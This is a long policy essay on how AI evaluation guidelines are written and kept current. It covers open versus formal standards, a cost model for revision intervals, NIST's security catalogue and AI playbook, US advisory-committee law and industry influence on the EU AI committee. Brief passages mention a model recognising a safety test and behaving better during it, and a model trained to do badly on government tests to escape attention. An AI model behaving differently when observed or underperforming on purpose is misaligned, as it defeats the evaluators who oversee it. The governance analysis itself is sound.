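MLCommons suggests a lasting division of labour in which ISO sets broad objectives by consensus, and organisations like MLCommons turn them into tests and keep changing the technical details. This would suit AI 800-2, because some parts of it age faster than others. A formal standard could require evaluators to use a benchmark hard enough to tell models apart, while evaluators kept an open list of suitable benchmarks and removed those that became saturated. An error in the list could reach the evaluators who relied on it within days. The committee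 would have to decide whether to trust a list that others could change after the vote.

### The argument from internet history

People who favour open standards often point to the internet. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) draw lessons for AI governance from four historical cases, including the internet's architecture.

In 1977, ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of rules for how computers should communicate. It published the basic seven-layer model in 1984. By then American researchers had a rival, TCP/IP, which they developed through numbered public memos called Requests for Comments. The ARPANET, the internet's main predecessor, switched to TCP/IP in January 1983. From 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy products that supported OSI, but dropped the rule in 1995 because TCP/IP had become the normal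 choice.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's technical standards, became known for wanting "rough consensus and running code". Under its 1996 rules, a specification could not advance to the second of three levels until at least two teams had independently built versions that worked together. Evaluators could adopt a similar test, requiring two laboratories to follow a practice separately and get matching scores before maintainers marked it as established. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tried to get matching scores in this way on GSM8K.

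The comparison has limits, though. TCP/IP had years of funding from the US Defense Department, and a popular version of the Unix operating system included it at little cost. It might have won even if a closed committee had designed it. Formal committees also produced some lasting work. The certificates that web browsers use to check a site's identity follow X.509, a format from the same family of standards as OSI.

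Mistakes are also easier to notice in networks than in AI tests, because messages fail to arrive when two computers follow different rules, while a badly designed evaluation still gives a plausible score. Network users all gain from choosing the same protocol, but an AI developer may gain from choosing the most lenient guideline.

### Balance, volunteers and competing formats

A formal committee has to balance the interests of its members, but the maintainers of an open guideline usually don't have to. Anyone could propose a change about housing discrimination, for instance, and the maintainers could reject it without hearing from any housing group. MLCommons itself repeats the saying that "standards are made by those in the room".

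Companies with a stake in the results can also write much of the guidance. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published its members' approaches to outside testing in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). It then asked NIST to draw on this and similar work in the TEVV standard (*FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard*, 2025). Its members know a great deal about testing, but they would also benefit from rules that matched what they already do. Similarly, MLCommons (2026) announced a programme, backed by Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the auditing firm KPMG, to assess the reliability of AI systems.

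Good governance can reduce this problem. Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse PanEval* describes an open evaluation project that no single organisation controls. But people who have no paid time to contribute benefit less from an equal right to do so.

Volunteers also leave. Several people who shaped the first SPDX drafts dropped out when their employers' priorities changed, and important work remained unfinished. In response, the group gave decision-making power to a rotating core of members, which kept the project going but concentrated control. A guideline that depends on volunteers could easily become as outdated as one from NIST, and readers might not notice if it was still labeled a living document on its website.

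Open projects can multiply, too. SPDX has a rival, CycloneDX, which many security teams prefer. Reuel and colleagues compare Evaluation Cards with 15 other formats and tools, including one called EvalCards. *PREP-Eval v1.0* is another protocol, under which evaluators register their plans before a test and explain any departures from them. Some of these projects serve different purposes, and competition may show which works best. Until then, a small testing company has to choose one with little evidence. Standards bodies could help by comparing them.

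### Standing with regulators

An open guideline also carries less legal weight than a formal standard. In the EU, companies get a presumption of compliance by following harmonised standards, but not by following an open guideline. A US agency could write an open guideline into a contract, but it would have to name the version. Otherwise, volunteers could change the supplier's obligations after the contract was signed.

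Regulators may use evaluators' work without adopting it. The EU's code of practice calls on developers of the most capable models to give external evaluators free access, Fortune reported, so somebody has to decide who qualifies. The European Commission's AI Office has invited experts to a workshop to help it develop requirements for these evaluators' independence and qualifications. An association's standard could be a starting point, but the AI Office would choose which parts to keep, and evaluators would have to persuade it again whenever they revised the standard.

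## How often should a guideline change?

Evaluators who find a problem with a guideline want it fixed quickly, but people who use the guideline to judge others' tests often want the text to stay the same. An auditor who begins checking a company in March needs the rules to be the same in June. A government agency cannot easily compare two bids if the suppliers tested their systems under different editions, and a supplier on a three-year contract will not want to retrain its staff every quarter.

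### Specific rules and lasting ones

Insurers want standards to be both stable and current. They could use a standard to decide which businesses to cover and at what price, so it has to be specific enough for an auditor to check and recent enough to prevent losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma. Either standards bodies revise their requirements as fast as the technology changes, or they keep to phrases such as "best practices", "at the cost of providing little guidance to users or auditors". The EU's code of practice takes the second approach by calling for "state-of-the-art" evaluations.

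Trout and colleagues compare how existing documents treat hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems present as fact. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Document | What it offers on hallucinations | Revision interval |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents | Specific safeguards, such as filters that check answers against sources, and outside tests that a system must pass | Three months |
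| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, with its generative AI profile | Recommended safeguards | Several years |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on company management systems | No mention of hallucinations, only a general duty to define ways of checking a system | Probably five years |

Three of the report's authors, including Trout, disclose that they work for the company that maintains AIUC-1. They concede that their standard is rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target". They give no figures on whether companies that follow it suffer fewer losses, so the comparison shows that specific rules need frequent revision but not that the extra work is worthwhile.

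Their historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to deal with fires from electrical equipment. In 1995 it investigated a device that cuts the power when a faulty wire starts to spark. It published a standard for the device in late 1996, and the US electrical code required it from 1999. Those four years were quick enough for household wiring, but Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double 12 times in four years, growing about 4,000-fold.

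### The argument that it is too early

Some people would rather not standardise AI testing yet. If nobody knows the best way to run a test, an official guideline may give a guess more authority than it deserves. Evaluators may then follow the guideline instead of looking for a better method, and the guess becomes hard to remove once contracts refer to the guideline.

Lan and colleagues accept part of this argument when it comes to research on the inner workings of neural networks. They think a new field benefits from a free-form start, and that researchers in this one still disagree about good practice. But they argue that the field now has enough experience to set minimum requirements, and that researchers will waste effort without them. Early mistakes can be corrected if the guidelines stay open to revision.

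One of their examples is a check on methods for explaining a model's behaviour. Researchers run the method on a model whose internal values they have scrambled. If it still produces a convincing explanation, they probably can't learn much about the real model from the method. This advice should remain useful for years, whichever methods become popular. Lan and colleagues also cite MIAME, a 2001 list of what biologists should report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once.

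The argument from immaturity is therefore much stronger against prescribing a method than against asking people to report what they did. Requiring every evaluator to use a 4,000-token limit could soon be harmful, whereas requiring them to state their limit leaves them free to pick a better one and helps others find out which limits work. Waiting also has a drawback, because companies and governments already base decisions on test scores. But the reply depends on somebody revising the guideline, which standards bodies do not always do.

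### A model of the best interval

The average age of the newest evidence behind a guideline is *L* + *R*/2, so a longer revision interval means older advice. A shorter one gives users more revisions to absorb. Let *s* be what each month of age costs users per month, through wasted tests and wrong conclusions, and let *c* be what each revision costs them. Their total cost per month is *s*(*L* + *R*/2) + *c*/*R*. The interval does not affect *sL*, which leaves

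*sR*/2 + *c*/*R*.

As *R* grows, the first term rises and the second falls. The derivative, *s*/2 − *c*/*R*², is zero when

*R* = √(2*c*/*s*).

Suppose users measure both losses in days of work. With *c* = 18 and *s* = 1, the best interval is 6 months. For advice that loses its value nine times more slowly (*s* = 1/9), it is 18 months. The interval is only three times as long because of the square root.

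A standards body can do well with a rough estimate of the best interval, provided the estimate is not several times too long or too short. In the six-month case, the lowest possible total is 3 + 3 = 6 days a month. An interval of 12 months raises it to 7.5, or 25% more, and an interval of 24 months raises it to 12.75, more than double.

The model also helps to show when a guideline should become two documents. Definitions of terms such as "validation" go out of date slowly, but changing them is expensive because contracts, training courses and old test results all depend on them. Suppose that *s* is 1/9 for the definitions and *c* is 162, nine times the figure for the methods. If both are in one document, each revision reopens everything, and the costs add up:

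| Document | Best interval (months) | Cost per month (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Methods alone | 6 | 6 |
| Definitions alone | 54 | 6 |
| Both together | 18 | 20 |

Users lose 12 days a month with two documents, compared with 20 with one, because the combined version gives them methods that are too old and definitions that change too often. But this result depends on changes to definitions requiring a lot of work. If *c* were 18 for both parts, splitting them would save only about a tenth, and that saving would disappear if adapting to a joint revision took users a fifth less work.

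Nobody seems to have measured *s* or *c* for an AI guideline, and both vary between users. A developer that tests a new AI system every month loses more from old advice than a hospital that tests one product a year. The model also leaves out the standards body's own costs, which matter for a small testing centre.

It also treats *c* as fixed, although a revision with 50 changes takes longer to absorb than one with five. Waiting longer between revisions postpones the work of absorbing changes but doesn't reduce it. A longer interval reduces only the work that users repeat for every revision, however small, such as amending a contract or notifying staff. If a standards body cut that fixed work by three quarters, the best interval would halve.

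Finally, the model assumes that advice goes out of date at a steady rate. After a sudden jump in AI ability, like the one on the UK's hardest cyber range, part of a guideline may need to change at once, even if the latest edition is only a week old.

### Continuous maintenance in US standards

Other fields have tried several ways to keep a standard current. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits the bodies that write US consensus standards, recognises three. The rules in ANSI (2025) distinguish them as follows:

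| Option | How the standard changes |
|---|---|
| Periodic maintenance | The committee reviews the whole text at least every five years, and approval normally expires after ten |
| Continuous maintenance | The committee considers proposals on any part of the text, according to a published schedule |
| Stabilised maintenance | The committee reviews the standard's status every ten years, an option open only to mature subjects outside health and safety |

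ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers, uses continuous maintenance for many of its standards. Anyone can propose a change at any time but must supply the exact wording and a justification, according to ASHRAE's *Standards and Guidelines Under Continuous Maintenance*. Under ASHRAE's *Continuous Maintenance Procedures*, the committee can accept the proposal for public review, accept it with changes, study it further or reject it. The committee should give reasons unless it accepts the wording unchanged, and it has 13 months to answer. Small changes come out as addenda between editions, and a new edition must follow within five years.

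ASHRAE updates Standard 90.1, on energy use in buildings, more often, with editions in 2019, 2022 and 2025. Don Brundage, who chairs the committee, told FacilitiesNet that the 2022 edition included 95 amendments, which he called fairly typical. ASHRAE (2022) put the number of addenda at "more than 80" in its foreword. HFM Magazine's *ASHRAE Standard 90.1 introduces new energy-saving requirement* reports that one addendum, on ventilation and temperature settings in unoccupied hospital rooms, was approved in 2025 and included in that year's edition.

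ASHRAE also plans to move two optional appendices on carbon emissions from the standard into a separate publication, according to HPAC's *ASHRAE Broadens Energy Standard 90.1 with New Companion Document*.

Standard 90.1 has kept changing under continuous maintenance, but 13 months is a long time to wait for an answer about AI. An evaluator who reported a new form of cheating in January might not hear back until the following February, and public review would still be to come. Continuous maintenance appeals to evaluators mainly because it guarantees them a response.

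ANSI has a quicker procedure for special circumstances. A committee can pass a provisional amendment by a two-thirds vote in a ballot as short as two weeks, without first trying to resolve the comments. The committee must start the normal process within 45 days, and the amendment lapses after two years at most. A committee could use such a procedure to warn evaluators about a broken benchmark while its members debated the permanent wording.

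### Living guidelines in medicine

Medical guideline writers have a similar problem when new trials keep appearing. In a living guideline, researchers search for new evidence continually, and when the evidence might change a recommendation, a panel can reconsider it without revising the rest of the document. Panels usually do this only for questions that matter to current decisions and are likely to have new results soon.

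The World Health Organization updated its guideline on COVID-19 drugs as trial results came in. It published its first recommendations, on corticosteroids, in September 2020, less than three months after researchers announced that one of these drugs had reduced deaths in a large British trial. In November 2020 it advised against remdesivir for hospital patients. In April 2022, after a new trial, it suggested remdesivir for people with milder illness who were at high risk of needing hospital care.

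Doctors evidently could use a guideline that changed its advice on a drug within 17 months. But medicine has advantages that AI testing lacks. Researchers register trials in advance, so panels know roughly what evidence is coming, and many panels rate its certainty with a common system, GRADE. AI evaluators have no equally established way to decide whether one laboratory's surprising result should change everyone's practice. A living guideline also needs people to search for and assess evidence all year, which was unusually easy to justify during the pandemic.

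### NIST's security catalogue

NIST already has a faster system for one of its guidelines, SP 800-53, a catalogue of the controls (safeguards) that organisations use to protect their information systems. In 2021 NIST opened a website where anyone could propose a new control or an edit at any time. NIST called it "a model" for how guidelines could keep up with changes in technology and society.

NIST publishes a proposal it thinks is worth pursuing as a "candidate" and opens a short comment period. Commenters can read one another's remarks, with names removed, which people who wrote to CAISI about AI 800-2 could not do. NIST releases only the new or changed controls for comment, as it explained in *Draft SP 800-53 Controls on Secure and Reliable Patches Available for Comment*, so nobody has to reread the whole catalogue.

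NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a page the agency still updates, records a revision that took 36 days from draft to publication. NIST published draft changes on software updates on 22 July 2025, took comments until 5 August and issued the final version, Release 5.2.0, on 27 August, 22 days after comments closed. The release added three controls, including one on finding the root cause of a failed update.

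Some users also kept up. Texas A&M System's *Updated Security Control Standards Catalog, September 2025* (2025) records that a group of public universities incorporated the release into its own rules on 3 September, a week after it came out. NIST had made this easier by publishing the controls in formats that software can read. But updating a catalogue takes much less work than changing the computer systems it covers, so this is evidence about only part of *c*.

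NIST has found a way to also protect users who want stability. Before an earlier release, 5.1.1, NIST (2023) held a two-week comment period in October 2023 and said that organisations could defer the changes. Those that needed the new controls could adopt them immediately, and the others did not have to interrupt their work.

The system has been less reliable about when revisions start. In its *SP 800-53 Comment Site FAQ*, NIST promises a major release (a new numbered revision) every two years, at most two minor releases a year, and extra major releases for critical issues. But Revision 5 of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (September 2020) was still current in November 2026. Even counting from the comment site's launch, NIST should have produced two major releases by the end of 2025.

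NIST has put new material into small releases. It calls Release 5.2.0 minor, although its own FAQ limits minor releases to corrections that add no new technical information. This probably helped users, who got three new controls without having to absorb a whole new revision. Still, about 21 months passed between the releases of November 2023 and August 2025, and NIST made the later one in response to a presidential order. NIST moves quickly once something prompts an update, but an open website has not been enough to produce regular updates.

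NIST could use the same process for AI 800-2 by numbering the practices and revising each one separately. The comment periods would be short, but a group like the fair housing coalition could finish its trial first and send a proposal whenever it was ready.

### The AI playbook's missed updates

NIST promised something similar for AI. It published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, with an online playbook of suggested actions for applying it. The framework would change occasionally and the playbook more often, much as the cost model implies they should. The *Playbook FAQ* said that there would be no "final version", that people could comment at any time, and that NIST would integrate their comments twice a year.

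NIST did not keep this promise. Its *Playbook Audit Log* lists a first draft in August 2022 and content updates in January and March 2023. The March update added or adapted suggested actions in 19 places. The last entry, from August 2023, covers search tags, formatting, a PDF and a new section for documents that relate the framework to other standards. By early December 2026, the suggested actions had apparently not changed for more than three and a half years, though NIST should have updated them about seven times in that period.

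NIST did add to its guidance on AI risk in 2024, when it published separate advice on generative AI. On its main website, NIST (2022) made a looser commitment to update the playbook "as needed". But on the playbook's own page in August 2026, NIST still promised updates about twice a year, under a banner in which it said the playbook would have to wait for a revision of the framework.

That revision was under way partly because the White House had told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion, as NIST (2023) notes in an update to its framework page. An evaluator with a better test for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI system, therefore has to wait for changes on unrelated subjects. Splitting a guideline into a fast part and a slow part achieves little if the fast part cannot change until the slow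 part does.

### Revision triggers

A standards body can also agree in advance on which events will start a review. NIST's FAQ on SP 800-53 allows "event-driven" releases, but only for critical issues. An evaluation guideline could list more precise triggers and link each one to the passage it affects.

One obvious reason to review a guideline is saturation of a benchmark it recommends. A standards body could agree to review the recommendation when the benchmark reaches Akhtar and colleagues' threshold for high saturation. It would have to specify the formula as well as the threshold, because the saturation index depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. It would also have to decide whether to replace the benchmark or keep it and compare models by time and cost.

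Another possible trigger is a failed replication, in which two laboratories follow the same practice and get different scores. Suppose they test a model on separate samples of questions, each with a standard error of one percentage point. The standard error of the gap between their scores is √2, or about 1.4 points. With a review threshold of 2.8 points, chance alone would trigger a review in about 5% of comparisons, or roughly once a year if laboratories made 20 comparisons a year. A threshold of 4.2 points would cut this to about once in 18 years but miss some real problems. The gap of more than five points in the Network's GSM8K pilot would have exceeded both thresholds.

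Conflicting studies could have the same effect. Lan and colleagues describe two, from 2023 and 2024, which a third study reconciled in 2025. A standards body could have marked the underlying methods as disputed in its guideline in 2024, without waiting to learn who was right.

Triggered revisions can save a lot of time. With a 24-month revision interval, a finding that arrives at a random moment waits an average of 12 months for the next edition, even if editors can add it on the last day. If the finding triggered a process as quick as NIST's for Release 5.2.0, users would have the new advice about five weeks after the draft.

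But somebody has to watch for the events and have time to respond. The playbook's record suggests that a small agency could miss a trigger as easily as a deadline. Companies might also dispute a replication mainly because their model did badly on the test. And a whole approach may slowly become outdated without any single event revealing it, so a guideline with triggers still needs a deadline for a full review, like ASHRAE's five years.

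### Measuring the right pace

Standards bodies could estimate *s* with much less guesswork by taking evaluations that followed an old edition, repeating them under current advice and counting how many conclusions changed. If two years of revisions changed almost none, revising every six months would be wasteful, but if a few months of revisions changed many, even an annual edition would be too slow. They would have to rerun the same models, or they could not separate the effect of better advice from that of better AI.

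For *c*, they could ask users to record their hours on each release, separating the fixed work from the work each change requires. Organisations that follow SP 800-53 would be good to ask first, because they have already dealt with several small releases.

Standards bodies would also need to know how quickly evaluators adopt new advice. If most take nine months to start following an edition, and a new one comes out every six months, they would always be behind the current edition. Shared records such as Every Eval Ever could reveal the delay, for instance by showing when evaluators begin to report a setting that a new edition asks for.

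NIST could try this with AI 800-2. When it publishes a final version, it could ask several laboratories to repeat tests they ran under the January 2026 draft and see which changes affected the results.

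## Who gets a seat, and who shapes the result?

If NIST asked laboratories to repeat their tests, it would have to choose which laboratories to ask, and its choice could affect the result. A company that runs thousands of evaluations can tell NIST which practices are slow, unclear or useless, but it also has a commercial interest in what the guideline says. For example, the developer of a model that often refuses chemistry questions may have good technical reasons for leaving refusals out of the score, but it would also want the higher score that results.

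Closer consultation gives a standards body better information and the people it consults more influence. At worst, this leads to capture, in which a body that should serve the public ends up serving the organisations it deals with.

Evaluators also have interests, since a testing company could profit from a guideline that recommended the kind of test it sells. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists several new state laws on independent AI testing, including one in Illinois that requires large AI developers to have yearly outside audits from 2028.

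### What members of the NIST AI Consortium may say

The consortium admits only organisations that are legal entities, so individuals cannot join in a personal capacity. This makes some sense for joint research, because NIST needs a partner it can hold to a contract. But a freelance researcher who finds a flaw in a popular benchmark would have to join through an employer or set up a company. A professor cannot sign for her university unless it has authorised her to.

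Because the contract names every participant, NIST knows who has had access to members' confidential material and could trace a leak more easily. But a member can't quickly ask an outside specialist to look at a strange result, and an employee who wants to report a problem without putting her name on a list has to use another channel.

The limits on public statements are stricter. Members may say that they are collaborating with NIST "to establish a new measurement science", but they must use a set text that includes a disclaimer that NIST does not endorse any product. NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" if they go beyond this wording. Members may repost consortium news only if it originally came from NIST, and they must submit drafts of opinion pieces for NIST's press staff to "review and clear".

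Without the set text, a company could advertise its membership as government approval of its products. Members may also speak more freely in meetings if they know nobody will quote them to a reporter. The rules are hardest on evaluators whose work depends on public criticism. An evaluator who believed the consortium had achieved nothing since August, or that a developer had talked a task group out of a useful test, would need NIST's permission to say so. NIST's FAQ gives no criteria or deadline for clearing an opinion piece, and it leaves unclear whether the rule covers everything a member writes about AI testing or only pieces about the consortium.

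Membership does not necessarily stop an organisation from criticising publicly. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, joined the consortium when it began, according to its *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium* (2024). In autumn 2026 it published two memos that criticised how the United States tests AI. But neither memo was mainly about the consortium, and the group may no longer be a member.

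NIST could prevent false claims of endorsement with a much narrower rule. The CEN and CENELEC code of conduct, as the European Commission quotes it, bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation when they use information from outside the official minutes. NIST could adopt a similar rule, forbid members to imply endorsement or disclose company secrets, and otherwise let them give their own opinions.

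### When US law requires advice to be public

A US agency that wants advice from a group of outsiders may have to get it in public. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972, partly because it worried that industry groups had too much private influence over agencies. The Act generally applies when an agency seeks advice from a group that it set up or controls and that includes people from outside the federal government. It does not cover every group an agency consults. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that it did not apply to a bar association committee that the Justice Department regularly consulted about potential judicial nominees.

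A committee under FACA needs a charter and members with a fair balance of views. The charter normally lapses after two years unless the agency renews it. The agency must usually announce meetings at least 15 days ahead, let the public attend and submit statements, keep detailed minutes and make the committee's papers available. It can close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets. Subcommittees that report to the main committee can usually meet in private.

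The Act does not apply when an agency asks people for their individual views or only exchanges information with them. NIST's choice of channel therefore affects how much the public can see:

| Channel | Does FACA normally apply? | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Comment period | No, because people write separately | The draft, and any comments NIST releases |
| Workshop | No, if people give individual views or exchange information | Whatever NIST publishes afterwards |
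| Research agreement | No, if members do joint research; less clear if they advise NIST as a group | Often little, since the law lets NIST protect some results for up to five years |
| Advisory committee | Yes | Members, minutes, papers and most meetings |

Whether a group counts as an advisory committee depends on how it works, even if its members have signed a research agreement. If NIST asked the consortium's task group on evaluation methods for a joint recommendation on AI 800-2, a critic could argue that the group had become an advisory committee. NIST would reduce that risk by asking each member separately, but it would lose much of the benefit of having members challenge one another before they give advice.

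FACA may therefore discourage agencies from using the groups it makes open. A chartered committee takes time to set up, and few companies would bring private test results to a public meeting. NIST could avoid part of this problem by asking one of its existing outside advisory committees to review the consortium's proposals in public, while the consortium's members kept the underlying test results private.

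### Who sits on the European AI committee

NIST published a list of the old consortium's members in 2024, so anyone could count the companies on it. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people in JTC 21, the committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to make one. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), it identified 143 participants:

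| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The researchers mainly searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others whom colleagues or conference profiles described as members. They could not confirm every claim. They saw no reason to expect a bias between groups, but there could easily be one, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while a trade union official gains less from doing so.

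The list was also incomplete. The European Commission said in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the committee had more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, the researchers would have missed 57. The combined share of corporations and consultancies could then be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 57 belonged to either, to 68%, if they all did.

The European Commission at first acknowledged that industry had a majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that civil society had many more experts on the AI committee than on those for other safety laws. But in a later reply to the EU's ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission cited a questionnaire that the committee launched in March 2025. The questionnaire found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents"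 made up more than half of the experts.

The two counts may not conflict. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants as industry, but some of them may have called themselves independent in the questionnaire. If all 24 consultants on its list were counted as independent, industry's share would fall from 55% to 38%. The committee's membership may also have changed between the two counts. Outsiders cannot check, because the questionnaire results are on a private website and the Commission gave no response rate.

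National delegations cast the committee's votes, so influence also depends on who sits on the national committees. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry had more than half the members of the French, British and Dutch national AI committees. Civil society had 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 British members. A multinational can join the national body in each country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert said that people from seven countries voiced similar opinions at a meeting and all turned out to have the same line manager.

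Headcounts can also understate the influence of smaller groups, because a few people with plenty of time can have more influence than many who rarely attend. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for the draft standards on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) runs a task group on inclusiveness. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference in the working groups. An official on one national committee, which Corporate Europe Observatory did not name, said that about 20 people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the text.

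### What it costs to take part

The consortium's application page mentions no membership fee, but NIST expects members to contribute expertise and other resources. Taking part in European committees can cost more because, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, organisations pay membership fees to national standards bodies and experts typically cover their own travel and hotels. A large company can easily afford this, but a small evaluation group may have to give up a project to attend.

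Time is probably a bigger burden than travel. An evaluator who spent one day a week on committee work, 46 weeks a year for three years, would give it 138 working days. A developer can make this work part of an employee's job, but an academic might get little credit for it and a freelancer would lose income. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that collecting members' feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job.

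The EU pays some of these costs. The Commission says it gives an average of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small companies, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. This covers all their work on standards, not only on AI, and most of it goes to the groups for small companies and consumers. The four organisations have no vote on European standards. The Commission's own evaluation found that the grants offset most of their costs, but that the length of the process and a lack of specialist skills still made it hard to take part.

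Newcomers also need access to the drafts. One expert from a non-profit waited nine months for documents, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) helps outsiders follow the committee, but all the committee's current projects are confidential, so readers who want details have to ask their national standards body. Anyone can comment during the formal public enquiry, but by then the working group has finished its draft. A commenter who wants to change the draft's structure has the same difficulty the fair housing coalition had with AI 800-2.

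CEN and CENELEC have a financial reason for secrecy because they sell their standards. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see harmonised standards, since they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that this right covers only standards it has listed in the Official Journal, not drafts, agendas or minutes. People could therefore read the rules for free without being able to find out who argued for them.

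### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Even an evaluator with a seat, a grant and a copy of the draft may know much less than the companies taking part. Kalkar and colleagues point out that developers hold most of the data, logs and model access that evaluators need. Developers therefore largely control what evaluators test, who does the testing and what the public learns about it. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access much like that of their own staff. Disputes have already arisen over what those evaluators may publish. Companies' control over this evidence is not in doubt, though Kalkar and her colleagues could benefit from wider access because they work for organisations that promote or provide independent evaluation.

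A standards body needs some confidential information from companies. For example, a company may know that its model recognises a common safety test and behaves better during it. If the company tells NIST in confidence, NIST can warn evaluators about the test, but the evaluators cannot check the evidence behind the warning. If NIST insisted on publishing the evidence, the company might not share it.

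Governments keep tests secret too. In June 2026 President Trump ordered his administration to develop a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models' hacking abilities. On 3 August an official said the details were final, Reuters reported (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents or say who had seen them.

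Some AI companies had a chance to discuss the tests. The White House invited Anthropic and, reportedly, OpenAI and Google to a meeting the next day. After the meeting, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported some of the plan's details, but the public still had no text to comment on. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later confirmed that the White House had not released the framework.

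Some secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to do badly on them and avoid the government's attention, and criminals could learn from the tasks. But the government could publish its general method, its rules for reporting results and the names of the people who decide. The UK AI Security Institute publicly described its hardest cyber range, the models' costs and a setup error that had helped them, so outsiders could judge how much the results meant.

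The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises the framework for having the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it. The government then asks developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before they release them to "trusted partners", for whom it has published no criteria. The memo proposes that research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards, and that NIST publish the criteria for partners. These centres rely on the government for money, not on AI developers, so they might be less willing to criticise an agency than a company.

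### Paid seats, disclosure and public records

Paying independent evaluators to take part would be fairly cheap. At an illustrative $800 a day, ten people each working 46 days a year would cost about $370,000, or just under 4% of the US centre's $10 million budget. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, calls for more funding of this kind.

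If NIST chooses and pays the ten, it might avoid its harshest critics, and the people it picks might go easy on it. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests an independently run fund with clear rules on who qualifies as an independent assessor. That fund would pay for tests of AI models, but a similar one could pay for committee seats.

Disclosure requires even fewer resources. In its complaint to the ombudsman, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients, under rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a requirement that would exclude AI companies and their expertise.

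That is a good argument against banning people with conflicts, but not against asking them to declare their interests. Trout and colleagues declared theirs when they compared AIUC-1 with other standards, so readers could take them into account. A consultant in JTC 21 could do the same and keep their seat. Some clients might object, but other committee members would know whether seven similar opinions came from seven organisations or one.

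Public minutes would help people outside the room. CEN and CENELEC could remove speakers' names but would have to keep each speaker's type of organisation so that readers could tell whose interests a proposal served. Publication might make some members more cautious, and companies would still need a private way to submit sensitive test results. A short public record of each proposal, the decision and the reason for it would avoid most of these problems.

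The ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission properly reviews standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies for more openness. A proposed EU law on standards may give it a stronger basis for this. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists new requirements on transparency and inclusivity among the proposal's main elements.

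The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and assign one to each audit. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to support the system. At present, a developer can drop an auditor that writes a harsh report. If the clearinghouse assigned auditors at random, a harsh report would not affect an auditor's chance of getting the next job.

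The proposal would not directly give anyone a say over NIST's guidelines, but it could help by creating more evaluators who have a steady income, evidence from real audits and less reason to please developers. The fee is voluntary, though, so developers might leave after a few bad results. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so a federal clearinghouse could also come under political pressure. The people who write the accreditation rules would also become a new target for lobbying, since they would decide which auditors could compete for work.

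### What would show capture

A large number of company seats is a reason to look for capture but does not prove it. Companies may win an argument because they are right, and a committee with few company members may still depend on drafts that companies wrote.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on company management systems, shows how difficult it is to tell attempted capture from ordinary business interest. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a Microsoft employee edited both the international standard and the related European project. An expert on both committees said that large technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt the standard. The Commission judged it unsuitable because it deals with risks to an organisation, while the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The push could be seen as attempted capture, but companies that already followed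 the standard had an ordinary reason to want one set of rules, and the international committee had designed it for a different purpose before the Act became law. Either way, a review by people outside the committee stopped the standard from becoming a route to compliance.

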